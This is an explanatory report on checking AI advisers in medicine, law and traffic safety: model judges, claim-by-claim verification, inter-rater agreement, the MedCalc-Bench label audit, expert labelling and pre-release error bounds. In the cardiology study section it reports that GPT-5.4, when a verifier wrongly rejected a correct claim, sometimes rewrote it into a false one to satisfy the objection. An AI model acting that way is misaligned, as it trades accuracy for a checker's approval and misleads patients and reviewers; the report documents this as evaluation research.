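The two sides nearly agreed on the style and language of the two better judgments, giving them 7 and 8 points out of 10, but they disagreed about the law. The committee found citations of provisions that do not exist, and a legal problem in GPT-4.1's judgment that the facts did not raise. Even the examiners thought the judgments looked valid at first glance.

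Three answers to one case are too few to estimate an error rate for model judges, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. The committee probably also knew that models had written the judgments, which could have made it stricter. But strictness alone would hardly explain a difference of 28 out of 30 points on whether the legal provisions were right, especially since GPT-4o had been given the correct analysis.

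Models did much better on narrow questions with a definite answer in the documents. Across 101 past cases, GPT-4.1 averaged 98.6% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about formal requirements, such as whether the public body had received notice of the appeal.

### Checking each claim against a guideline

A pipeline can check each claim in an answer against an authoritative text and rewrite the claims that fail, instead of marking the answer as a whole. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested this approach on 160 questions about four European heart guidelines.

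GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven confident sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, the verifier, split the answer into single claims, and a search program found the five most relevant guideline passages for each general claim. The verifier marked each of these claims as supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims, and the verifier checked the new answer, for up to three rounds. The team tried four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, producing 1,920 final answers.

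The verifier flagged 606 claims in the first round. The researchers audited all of them by hand, and a practising internist confirmed the hallucinations.

| What the audit found | Claims |
|---|---|
| Real hallucination | 284 |
| Correct claim, wrongly refuted | 235 |
| Claim correct according to another source | 50 |
| Claim from a different version of the guideline | 37 |

Only 47% of the objections were to real hallucinations, so a developer who treated every objection as an error would have counted about twice as many hallucinations as were really detected.

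After the corrections, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) contained at least one claim that the verifier still refuted and that was actually wrong. The paper describes the change from 284 hallucinations to 32 answers as a reduction of roughly an order of magnitude, but this compares claims with answers. The final answers contained 49 such wrong claims, so the reduction from 284 was about 83%, which is still large.

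Rewriting introduced 17 of those 49 errors. When the verifier rejected a correct claim, GPT-5.4 sometimes replaced it with a false one to satisfy the objection.

The 1.7% also leaves out wrong claims that the verifier accepted. The internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. Across the 14,274 accepted claims, that would be about 450 errors, or roughly one for every four answers. The range is wide, but the verifier may well have missed more errors than it caught.

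The missed errors were small deviations from the guideline rather than invented claims. One answer put a threshold for a fast atrial rhythm at 175 beats per minute instead of the guideline's 170. Another raised a recommendation from class IIa to class I, the strongest. Wrong numbers also made up 42% of the distinct hallucinations that the verifier caught. A program that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the guideline could help catch such errors.

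Repeating the check also helped. The 284 hallucinations were repeated instances of 59 distinct ones. With any one search method, a single run caught 36% to 41% of the 59, while three runs combined caught 71% to 80%. All 12 runs cost only about 20 cents per question. But combining runs also adds up their false objections, and the 59 include only hallucinations that at least one run caught.

### Measuring agreement between checkers

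Masimov and colleagues then had GPT-5.4, as a second judge, review all 606 refuted claims and 300 of the supported ones, using the same passages and instructions as the verifier. In the table, "accepts" includes claims that GPT-5.4 marked as unverifiable.

| | GPT-5.4 rejects | GPT-5.4 accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier rejects | 383 | 223 | 606 |
| Verifier accepts | 11 | 289 | 300 |
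| Total | 394 | 512 | 906 |

The two models agreed on 672 of the 906 claims (383 + 289), or 74.17%. The verifier rejected 66.9% of the claims and GPT-5.4 rejected 43.5%. If each had decided at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 47.80% of the claims by chance, with both rejecting 29.1% and both accepting 18.7%.

Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that two checkers actually reach:

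κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.7417 − 0.4780) / (1 − 0.4780) = 0.505

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement. Shi and colleagues compared a model judge with clinicians and found a kappa of 0.73.

Kappa matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. The 906 claims contain a far higher share of rejections than the pipeline's usual output. If the rates in the table held for all 606 rejected and 14,274 accepted claims, the two models would agree 95% of the time, but kappa would be about 0.48.

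For the same reason, kappa can be low even when people rarely disagree. The clinical reviewers in Farrow and colleagues' study agreed on 84% of the answers that contained plainly wrong facts or instructions. Fleiss' kappa, a version that allows the pair of reviewers to change, was 0.29 because most verdicts were "yes". Developers should therefore report the raw counts along with kappa.

Neither measure shows which checker is right. A developer needs expert labels to find that out, and with enough of them can also correct a judge's average error.

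### Experts, laypeople and models as detectors

*MEDHALU* (Agarwal, Jin and colleagues) compares how well medical experts, laypeople and models detect false medical answers. Its dataset contains 2,077 answers to health questions, about three-quarters of them with deliberate errors written by GPT-3.5. Thirty people with a degree in health or medicine and 30 without one judged a sample of 500 answers.

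The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding false answers and for finding sound ones. Labeling every answer false would give 74% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.43.

| Detector | Questions from health articles | Questions sent to a US medical library | Questions about medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Laypeople | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
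| GPT-4 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Experts did best on all three sets, though their lead was small on the questions sent to the library, which were much longer than the others. Laypeople did worse on every set, so a notice telling users to check the advice themselves offers limited protection.

The comparison is less favourable to experts than it looks, because they also consulted references such as UpToDate and the UK's National Health Service website, while the models answered from memory. All three models are old, and the PARCEL tests suggest that a newer one can do much better with the source in its prompt. When Agarwal and colleagues added experts' reasoning to the prompt, GPT-4's macro-F1 rose by an average of 6.3%.

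The study reports an average kappa of 0.83 between the experts and the intended labels, but the experts' accuracy on the three sets was 81%, 59% and 73%. Raw agreement can never be lower than kappa, so these figures cannot come from the same judgements, and the study does not explain the inconsistency.

### When the teacher and the judge are related

Developers often use one model, or two from the same company, to write the training answers and to judge the trained model's answers. In the AlpaCare study, GPT-3.5 did both. A judge that has learned the same false rule as the model that wrote the training answers will mark answers that repeat it as correct.

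The cardiology study has the most direct evidence that checkers share mistakes. GPT-5.4 rejected 113 of the 235 correct claims (48%) that the verifier had wrongly refuted, but only 3.7% of the claims that the verifier had accepted. The two models may share mistakes partly because both come from OpenAI. But they also read the same passages under the same instructions, and some claims may be hard to judge.

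Other results suggest that a model can still be of some use in judging its own answers or those of a related model. With the guideline passages in its prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected 234 of the 284 hallucinations (82%) in the cardiology answers it had written. In the MedHalu tests, GPT-3.5 was about as good as GPT-4 at detecting false answers that GPT-3.5 had written, although it had written them on request and might not have made those errors otherwise. In the Polish exam, GPT-4o did not favour the related model GPT-4.1, but it gave all three models far too many points.

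Graders from different companies can also miss the same errors. Farrow and colleagues graded 2,039 pairs of HealthBench answers with GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Z.ai's GLM 5.2. The original answer beat the altered one in 31% of pairs with GPT-4.1, 40% with Gemini, 41% with GLM and 34% by majority vote. All three graders were close to chance when the error was a wrong threshold, because the rubrics rarely had a criterion that covered it.

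None of these studies isolates the effect of using related models, because the models also differ in age and strength. The benefit of choosing a judge from another company is therefore unknown. The evidence for giving the judge an authoritative source is stronger.

Disagreement between judges can help decide which claims an expert should read first. GPT-5.4 reviewed 300 accepted cardiology claims and rejected 11, three of which the internist found wrong. Among 89 claims drawn at random from the other 289, only two were wrong. Masimov and colleagues suggest that a second judge could catch most of the remaining errors, but their sample included every disputed claim and fewer than a third of the undisputed ones. At the sampled rate of two errors in 89 claims, the 289 undisputed claims would contain six or seven errors, about twice as many as the second judge caught.

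## What expert labelling adds

An expert label is a judgement or corrected answer from someone qualified in the field, such as a physician, a lawyer or a traffic engineer. A developer has to decide whether the expert's time is worth paying for. The argument that it is rests on four claims:

- Generated answers contain errors.
- Laypeople and automatic checks miss some of these errors.
- The missed errors can harm people who follow the advice.
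- Experts catch enough of them at a bearable cost.

The first two claims have good support. Audits of generated pairs regularly find errors or unsupported additions, laypeople did worse than experts in the MedHalu tests, and physician-written rubrics missed most of the wrong doses that Farrow and colleagues planted. Model judges may also be weak on safety. *Fully Open Meditron* compares its judge with 204 human raters and reports that, on harmlessness and fairness, the judge separated good answers from bad less sharply than clinicians did.

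There is less evidence about harm. Reviewers in the study by Farrow and colleagues usually expected the planted errors to affect care, but the study did not follow any patients. In law, judges have fined lawyers for citing invented cases in court filings.

The hardest question is whether experts catch enough errors to justify their cost, because full review is impractical for most datasets. If a physician needed five minutes per pair, reviewing StethoLM's 77,027 pairs would take about 6,400 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Most projects therefore have experts check a small part of the data, and the benefit depends heavily on which part they check.

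### The MedCalc-Bench audit

Doctors use medical scores to turn a patient's details into a number that guides care. The LACE score, for example, estimates the risk that a patient will soon return to hospital. A patient who stayed four days (4 points) after an emergency admission (3 points), with an illness index of 2 (2 points) and two recent emergency visits (2 points), scores 11.

MedCalc-Bench tests whether language models can calculate 55 medical scores from patient notes in published case reports. It has 10,053 training cases and 1,047 test cases. To produce the labels, GPT-3.5 matched notes to scores, GPT-4 extracted the relevant details, and the researchers' scripts applied the formulas. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), Ye, Tawfik and colleagues checked these labels in three phases.

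The team first audited the test set using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. They gave the model each case with its label, the details GPT-4 had extracted and the scoring rule. They ran the audit five times per case and counted a label as a likely error if at least four runs marked it as wrong. The audit flagged 279 labels (26.6%).

One label is for a man with diabetes and dangerously acidic blood. Doctors use the anion gap to look for the cause of such acidity. It is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate, here 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. A common correction adds 2.5 for every gram per decilitre by which albumin, a blood protein, falls below 4. The man's note gives no albumin level, so GPT-4 used his haemoglobin level of 17.1 instead, which made the label 30 + 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −2.75. An albumin level of 17.1 is physiologically impossible. The correct label is that the corrected gap can't be calculated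 from the note.

Other labels were wrong because of faulty scripts. One script counted an item twice in a score for consciousness. Some questions did not suit the patient. One asked for a correction that applies to high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low.

In the second phase, Ye and colleagues had five copies of Gemini calculate each score from the note and the question, with web search and a tool for running code but without the original label. They accepted a new label if at least four copies agreed, or if three agreed and another came very close. This produced labels for 887 test cases. In 220 of them, the new label differed from the original by more than 5%, and another 66 were labelled as impossible to calculate. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the whole test set, so the paper states that at least 27% of the labels are likely wrong or incomputable. The first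 phase gave a similar rate, but this is weak confirmation because both phases used the same model.

Three physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of the 286 cases, one physician per case, without seeing either label. Their answers agreed with the new label in 37 cases (74%) and with the original label in 10 (20%).

The 20% accuracy applies only to the 50 cases, which the team chose from those where the two labels disagreed most, and not to the whole benchmark. If all 761 unflagged labels and 20% of the 286 flagged ones are right, then about 818 of the 1,047 original labels, or 78%, are right. The true figure would be lower if some unflagged labels are wrong, and higher if the original label was right more often in the less extreme disagreements.

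The same calculation gives 22% wrong labels, so 27% is not a strict minimum. Ye and colleagues expect the true rate to be higher because the five copies did not agree on the other 160 cases, which are probably the hardest. That is plausible, but no physician checked those cases.

### What the physicians contributed

The machine phases made the physicians' review much more efficient. If 22% to 27% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of 50 would contain about 11 to 14 wrong ones. The physicians disagreed with the original label in 40 of the 50 cases the team selected.

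The physicians also disagreed with the new label in 13 cases, although several copies of Gemini had agreed on it. Voting removes random errors, but five copies of one model can all misread a scoring rule in the same way. When a physician's answer exposed such a mistake, the team looked for its cause in Gemini's reasoning. They then corrected the labels of unreviewed cases with the same question, so one physician's answer could correct many labels.

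This way of choosing cases misses errors that GPT-4 and Gemini shared, because no physician saw a case when their labels agreed. A developer who copies the method should also give experts a random sample of undisputed answers, as Masimov and colleagues did with the cardiology claims that their verifier had accepted.

The benchmark's developers had already reviewed the labelled test cases by hand, and another team had recommended removing 10.3% of them after a clinician's review but treated the rest as valid. It is hard to say why these earlier reviews found so many fewer problems. One possible reason is that a missing albumin level is easy to overlook when checking a finished calculation but obvious when doing the calculation oneself. If so, the task experts are given matters as much as their qualifications.

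### Training on the corrected labels

Ye and colleagues also tested whether label errors affect a model trained on them. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 cases, one with the original labels and the other with the labels that Gemini had recalculated.

The training method was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the good ones. For each case, the model wrote eight answers, and each earned a reward of

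R = 0.1 × F + 0.9 × C

F is 1 if the program can read the answer's format, and C is 1 if the answer matches the label within 5%. Training then makes an answer more probable if its reward is above the average of the eight rewards, and less probable if it is below.

Suppose a training case has the same fault as the anion-gap case. Seven of eight answers correctly state that the score is unknown, and the eighth confuses haemoglobin with albumin and gets −2.75. Under the original label, the seven receive a reward of 0.1 each and the eighth receives 1. The average is 0.21, so training pushes the model towards the mistake and away from the correct refusals. The original labels always contained a value, so a model trained on them never received the full reward for declining to answer.

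Before training, both copies answered 28% of the physicians' 50 cases correctly. The next table gives their accuracy late in training.

| Test cases | Trained on original labels | Trained on recalculated labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cases with physicians' answers | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 cases with recalculated labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The gain of 13.5 points on the physicians' cases is good evidence that wrong labels can damage a model. It does not measure the benefit of training on expert labels, because Gemini produced the better training labels and the physicians supplied the test answers. To measure that benefit, the team would have needed to train a third copy of the model on expert labels.

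Developers should also expect a smaller gain on ordinary questions, because the 50 cases are those where the two sets of labels disagreed. The gain on the 887 cases was about 9 points, but the second copy had an advantage there because the same process produced its training labels and the test labels. On a medical exam benchmark and two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench, the gain averaged about 1 point. The paper gives a range of 10.6 to 16.6 points for the main result, but this seems to reflect variation between stages of training, not the small number of questions, so the real uncertainty is wider.

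Wrong labels also distorted the scores of models that had never trained on them. Four leading models from early 2026 scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the 887 cases under the original labels. According to Ye and colleagues, those labels understated the models' accuracy by 16 to 23 points. A developer could easily have rejected a good model because of errors in the test.

Corrections help only if people use them. The benchmark's developers began publishing revised versions in November 2025. When Anthropic announced its healthcare product in January 2026, it reported scores that were probably based on the original labels, judging by the audit team's attempt to reproduce them.

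### Other ways to use expert time

Experts can review the instructions that produce the data instead of the data itself. For *Fully Open Meditron*, four physicians examined the prompts for the teacher model and three sample pairs per prompt template, and settled disagreements by discussion. Their review led to four changes:

- Limits on "outdated" content no longer excluded treatments that are still standard where resources are scarce.
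- Cases had to describe how the disease progressed and where the patient was.
- Questions could include realistic distractions, but answers had to follow the evidence strictly.
- The team dropped weak sources, such as the wiki WikiDoc, and phrasing that assumed an American setting.

These corrections are valuable because a fault in a prompt can affect every pair the prompt produces. The physicians' experience in Africa, Europe and the United States probably helped too, since someone who has worked only in well-equipped hospitals might have agreed that an older treatment was outdated. A rule about location could prevent errors like TrafficSafetyGPT's advice to call the Irish police.

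Generated data make up about 64% of the training set. The paper acknowledges that checking three pairs per template limits systematic errors but not errors in individual pairs, so the review could miss a wrong dose that appears in only one pair. For questions with a known answer, the developers added an automatic check in which the teacher model tried up to eight times until its final answer matched the known one. This check reuses labels that people had already made, but it does not cover the reasoning before the final answer, and it cannot be applied to the many open questions that have no answer key.

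The fine-tuned models did better than their base models, and the largest rose from 47.2% to 53.8% on average across five medical benchmarks. The developers did not train a version without the physicians' changes, so it is not known how much those changes contributed to the gain. They did test the effect of removing parts of the data one at a time. Removing the pairs from existing public datasets lowered the average to 49.7%, but removing the generated pairs based on clinical guidelines raised it slightly, to 54.3%.

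Reviewing every item is practical for a small test set. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find and correct medical errors in English, Chinese and Arabic. Language models helped turn exam questions into clinical notes, one version with the right answer and another with a wrong one. Three language-technology researchers, each a native speaker, removed invented or unnatural content. Two clinicians then independently reviewed every note.

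The clinical review still found problems. In the English test set, 7.5% of the notes were labelled with the wrong error category, most often through confusion between "management" and "treatment". In Chinese, one clinician found problems in 5% of the notes and the other in 6.5%, mainly measurement units that did not follow clinical usage. In Arabic, about 12% had problems such as outdated procedures or inappropriate corrections.

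The Arabic result is the best evidence here that experts catch errors careful non-experts miss. The English and Chinese results are weaker evidence, because a wrong category or an unusual unit may not affect anyone's care. The clinicians also saw the existing notes and labels, so they may have accepted some errors they would have avoided when writing the notes themselves.

The models tested did not do well enough to replace the clinicians. GPT-4o correctly judged whether an English note contained an error 59.6% of the time, and the best model, Doubao-1.5 from China, was right 77.9% of the time. Guessing should be right about half the time. Newer models would probably do better.

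Experts can also write the examples that a teacher model works from. Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) tried this in *ExpertGenQA* with American railway safety, a field close to road traffic. They took 147 expert-written question-answer pairs from Federal Railroad Administration documents and sorted them into questions about applying a policy, handling a scenario and understanding a term. GPT-4o then wrote new questions in each style about every topic in the agency's documents. After removing near-duplicates, the team had 7,140 questions.

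A search model has to find the passage that answers a question. After one was trained on questions generated from expert examples, its first result was correct for 36.98% of expert-written questions, up from 23.96%. Training on 8,030 questions made from templates, without expert examples, added only 3.64 points. The expert examples seem to have mattered more than the number of questions, although the test questions were of the same kind as the examples, which probably helped. Language models used as judges tended to rate fluent questions above useful ones. The experiment did not test whether the generated answers were right.

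Copying one person's label to many similar items also saves effort. Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025), in *STAR*, used this method to train a program that detects health advice. Software sorted similar texts into 40 groups, a person labelled the central text in each, and the other texts in the group received the same label. The program classified 85.1% of the test texts correctly, compared with 81.6% for GPT-4o. But it detects only whether a text contains advice, not whether the advice is correct. Copying labels for correctness would be risky, because two answers that differ only in the dose would probably end up in the same group.

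### When experts disagree

An expert label can give a false sense of certainty when a question has no single right answer. Physicians' comments in the MedCalc-Bench audit suggest two common causes of this ambiguity. Many notes follow a patient for weeks or months, but the question does not specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. Scoring rules also change over time and differ from place to place.

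Two competent physicians could give answers that differ by a factor of more than two when converting a dose of methadone, an opioid, into an equivalent dose of morphine, because some American states still publish guidance that reflects an older rule. Under that rule, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention multiplied daily doses above 60 mg by 12. The agency now multiplies by 4.7 and warns that the result becomes unreliable at higher doses. For 70 mg of methadone a day, the older rule gives 840 mg of morphine and the current one gives 329 mg.

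A second expert would reveal such a disagreement, but resolving it requires a question that specifies the date, the place and the version of the rule. The label should record these details too. Experts also need the option to answer that the information is insufficient. Ye and colleagues had one physician per case, so they could not measure how often physicians disagree. They recommend that several clinicians from different institutions label each case, and suggest that when doctors interpret a criterion differently, the best label may be a distribution of answers instead of one number.

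A draft answer can also sway experts, a bias known as anchoring. To reduce it, the audit team hid both labels from the physicians in the final phase. Earlier, one physician had checked seven of Gemini's objections while reading its explanations, and agreed with all seven. This is not evidence of anchoring, because the physicians who worked without seeing the labels disagreed with 80% of the original ones, and at that rate seven agreements in a row would happen about one time in five (0.8⁷ = 0.21). It is also poor evidence that the objections were sound, because the physician chose the cases and saw Gemini's argument before judging them.

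Hiding the draft slows experts down, since working out an answer usually takes longer than reading one. A reasonable compromise is to have experts answer a sample of the questions without seeing the drafts, compare their answers with the generated ones, and review the drafts for the rest. If experts find far fewer errors when they see the drafts, anchoring is a likely reason.

Fatigue may also make graders less accurate. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) limited their test of answers about a television manual to 100 questions to avoid overwhelming their three graders. With seven models to compare, each grader still had to judge 700 answers. All three chose the same category for only 63% of the answers, even though they could check the manual. None of these projects measured whether graders became less accurate as they went on. A developer could test this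 by showing graders some answers twice, once early and once late.

### Whether models can do the labelling

Stronger models may now label some tasks better than experts do. The MedCalc-Bench audit partly supports this. Gemini's labels came much closer to the physicians' answers than labels based on GPT-4's work, and the difference came from using a newer model with search, code and repeated runs. Ye and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Roeschl and others in which a model pipeline calculated cardiovascular risk scores better than physicians did. Calculation suits models because the rules are published and a program can do the arithmetic. Physicians make mistakes in such work, so their answers are not a perfect standard either.

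This objection is weaker for advice that depends on local practice or on facts the question leaves out. Experts are also still needed to establish that the model is better, because without the 50 physician answers, the team would have known only that two models disagreed.

Lewis and colleagues' television study is sometimes relevant to the broader claim that generated training data are better than human data. They compared training sets for Llama 3 8B, and the prompt for each question included a passage from the manual. The table gives the graders' verdicts on 100 answers from each version of the model. Answers graded "good" include those that correctly said the passage did not contain the answer.

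| Training data | Good answers | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 75 | 13 |
| Human questions, model answers corrected by a person | 69 | 14 |
| Human questions, model answers corrected by GPT-4o | 70 | 13 |
| Questions and answers by GPT-4o | 78 | 9 |
| Questions and answers by Llama 3 | 82 | 7 |
| Questions and answers by Llama 3, plus 100 refusals | 91 | 6 |

Models trained on generated data did better than those trained on the crowdsourced set. But people wrote only the questions in the crowdsourced set. Llama 3 wrote the answers, and either one of the researchers or GPT-4o corrected them. The experiment therefore did not compare generated answers with answers written by people, let alone by experts. Only the model trained with extra refusals was significantly better than Llama 3 without fine-tuning, and the crowdsourced sets had no extra refusals.

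The result for manual correction casts more doubt on the value of expert labelling, because a model trained on data corrected by a person was no better than one trained on data corrected by GPT-4o. But a television manual is an easy case, since any careful reader can check an answer against the passage. The person who did so was a researcher, not a television specialist. Lewis and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other subjects but leave tests in medicine and law to future work.

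Their explanation for the success of generated data matters for specialist advisers. They measured how familiar each question-answer pair was to Llama 3 by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for text the model predicts better. They then built two training sets, each half from GPT-4o and half from Llama 3. One favoured the more familiar pair for each passage and the other the less familiar one. The manual supported 91.0% of the claims made by the model trained on the more familiar pairs and 88.3% of those made by the other model.

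This fits the finding that unfamiliar facts can cause hallucination. It also suggests that experts may help more by correcting a model's draft than by writing answers from scratch, since a corrected draft keeps most of the familiar wording. However, a draft can also bias the expert's judgement towards what it says. No experiment here compares the two effects.

In law, Bashir and colleagues present their question-answer pairs from German statutes as a robust alternative to manual annotation. On open questions about the Civil Code, their fine-tuned Gemma 3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 with minimal reasoning (76.4% against 74.7%). But on questions about real legal documents, GPT-5 scored much higher (77.2% against 54.5%).

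But GPT-4.1, rather than a lawyer, judged the open answers among those, and a program scored the multiple-choice ones. To justify using a model judge, the paper cites high agreement with human experts in an earlier study of a compliance chatbot. That is some support, but GPT-4o gave generous marks in the Polish procurement exam, which is a reason to check the judge on German civil law too. The paper also did not test a model trained on pairs that lawyers had written or corrected, so it cannot show that generated pairs are as good.

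GPT-4 also reviewed the generated training pairs, and its decisions show where a lawyer's time might be best spent.

| Type of question | Pairs before review | Pairs kept | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a clause means | 12,048 | 9,993 | 17% |
| A client's question in everyday words | 12,194 | 8,986 | 26% |
| A short scenario | 7,094 | 4,485 | 37% |
| A problem involving several sections | 441 | 441 | 0% |

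The share of rejected pairs rose with difficulty, then fell to zero for the hardest type. Bashir and colleagues take this as a sign that the review mainly removed noise and repetition. Some of the rejected pairs were duplicates, and repetition may be rarer among complex problems. Still, a model that combined several provisions probably made some mistakes. Under the printed review prompt, GPT-4 compares pairs with a single clause, so the review may not have suited problems that depend on several. At five minutes each, a lawyer could read all 441 of these problems in about 37 hours.

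## Deciding whether an adviser is ready for release

Experts can read only some of an adviser's answers before its release. From that sample, the developer has to judge how often the adviser is wrong and how badly. A few hundred answers can rule out a high overall error rate, but they reveal little about rare, dangerous errors.

### What a clean sample can prove

Suppose experts read n randomly chosen answers and find no errors. If a share p of all the adviser's answers were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

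p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a random sample of n answers contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the adviser's error rate is close to 3/n for samples of more than about 30 answers. An error rate above the bound is still possible, but it would produce a sample with no errors less than one time in 20.

| Answers read without finding an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
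| 15 | 18% |
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top row matches the three question-answer pairs per template that physicians read for *Fully Open Meditron*. Reading 3,000 answers at five minutes each would take 250 hours. Even with an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate, an adviser that answers 100,000 questions a month could give about 100 wrong answers each month.

A single error among 300 answers raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. If the developer fixes that error and repeats the test with the same questions, an error-free result proves very little, because the fix was aimed at one of those questions. The corrected version needs to be tested on a new sample of questions.

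The formula assumes that the experts recognise every error, but the medical experts in the MedHalu tests missed some. If experts notice 80% of errors, finding none in a sample of 300 gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 1.2% instead of 1%.

Testing an adviser on a sample of questions assumes that the sample resembles what people will ask, which is hard to arrange. Before release there are no real questions to draw from, and a test question written by a professional may be much clearer than one from a frightened patient.

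### Rare and severe errors

Suppose 1% of the questions an adviser receives are about children's doses, and it gives a dangerous dose in 5% of those cases. The overall rate of this error is one in 2,000 answers. A random sample of 300 answers would include about three on children's doses, and would have a 14% chance of containing at least one dangerous answer. If experts instead read 60 answers about children's doses, the chance would be 95%.

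Checking for severe errors requires separate samples from the subjects where a mistake could do the most harm. If experts found no errors in 300 answers about children's doses, the upper bound on the error rate for that subject would be 1%. Since questions about those doses make up 1% of all questions, dangerous children's doses would make up at most 0.01% of all answers. A random sample of all answers would need to include about 30,000 to support the same conclusion.

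Targeted samples contain a much larger share of difficult questions than ordinary use does, so pooling their results doesn't give the overall error rate. To estimate that rate, the developer multiplies the error rate in each subject by that subject's share of real questions and adds the products. Targeted sampling also finds only the dangers that someone thought to look for, so a random sample is still necessary.

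### Correcting a model judge with expert labels

A model judge can grade every answer, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference is a method that uses a small expert sample to correct the judge's average error. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate as

θ̂ = p̂ − (1/m) × Σⱼ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ)

Here p̂ is the share of answers the judge flags as wrong in a large set without expert labels, and m is the number of answers in a separate set that experts also read. Ŷⱼ is 1 if the judge flags answer j, and Yⱼ is 1 if the experts find it wrong. Otherwise each is 0.

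Suppose the judge flags 4% of an adviser's 10,000 answers as wrong. In a separate sample of 400 answers, it flags 18 (4.5%), but experts find 28 wrong (7%). The judge's rate is 2.5 percentage points too low in the sample, so the corrected estimate of the adviser's error rate is 4% plus 2.5 points, or 6.5%.

The paper also gives the variance of the estimate, which determines its margin of error. With d for the share of answers on which the judge and the experts disagree, it is

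p(1 − p)/n + (d − (θ − p)²)/m

where θ is the true error rate, p is the rate at which the judge flags answers, and n is the size of the large set. Suppose that 12 of the judge's 18 flags were right. It then missed 16 errors and raised 6 false alarms, so d is 22/400, or 5.5%. The part of the variance that comes from the 400 expert-read answers is about 35 times larger than the part from the other 10,000. The estimate is 6.5% give or take 2.3 points.

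The expert sample alone would have given 7%, give or take 2.5 points, so the 10,000 extra grades hardly improved the precision. A better judge would help more; if all 18 flags had been right, the margin would have been 1.6 points. For a developer who already has 400 expert labels, the method mostly guards against trusting the judge's 4% figure.

The correction depends on several assumptions:

- The expert-read answers are a random sample from the same pool as the others. Answers chosen because the judge flagged them would not do.
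- The experts' labels are right.
- The adviser, the judge and the judge's instructions are the same for both sets.
- There are enough expert labels for the margin of error to be reliable.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding by Eyre and Madras that correcting an LLM judge's scores with expert labels can do worse than using the expert labels alone when there are very few of them. The paper's software requires at least 15 expert labels. In about 3.7 million simulated trials, statistical tests kept their false positive rate near the intended level when they used the correction, but not when they used uncorrected judge scores.

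Fifteen labels are far too few to evaluate an adviser. If 7% of its answers were wrong, a random sample of 15 would contain no errors about a third of the time. Larger samples can still miss severe errors. If one answer in 1,000 were severely wrong, a sample of 400 would include no such answers about two-thirds of the time, leaving the correction with no severe errors to use.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight λ between 0 and 1, based on how useful its grades are. In the example, the estimate becomes 7% + λ × (4% − 4.5%). A worthless judge gets a weight near 0, which keeps the estimate close to the experts' 7%, and an accurate one gets a weight near 1, which brings it close to 6.5%.

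### Stages before release

In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which proposes testing these devices in the laboratory and then in increasingly realistic conditions. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices through the FDA, lists the later checks in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026): a test on past patient data, a silent trial, conversations with actors playing patients, review of real cases by clinicians, and a prospective study. According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA wants developers to test the finished product as users will encounter it, because prompts, retrieval and filters can change how the underlying model performs.

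Most of these steps would suit a legal or traffic adviser too. Testing could start with a held-out set of questions written by experts. The 2025 Polish procurement exam, which all three models failed, was such a test. Experts also need to check the answer key, since wrong labels in MedCalc-Bench made good models look worse than they were. The set should stay private, because a model may have been trained on a public one. WSGR notes that the FDA has asked whether outside bodies could keep such test sets secret.

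**Severity grading** separates harmless errors from dangerous ones. The FDA's paper places each function of a product on a grid, with its independence on one axis and the harm from a wrong output on the other. In Innolitics's examples, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on adjusting insulin or whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high. The grid grades functions, but a developer can grade individual errors the same way and set a separate limit for each grade.

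*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) summarises a study in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics that shows why one average is not enough to decide whether an adviser is ready for release. A model's guidance to clinicians agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of patient visits involved an actively harmful recommendation. In the harmful cases, the model most often recommended unsuitable medication or failed to mention a critical possible diagnosis.

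A silent trial comes closer to real use. The adviser receives real cases as they arrive, and its answers are recorded but hidden from the people making decisions. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 of them in 16 countries. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent trials for high-risk uses of language models.

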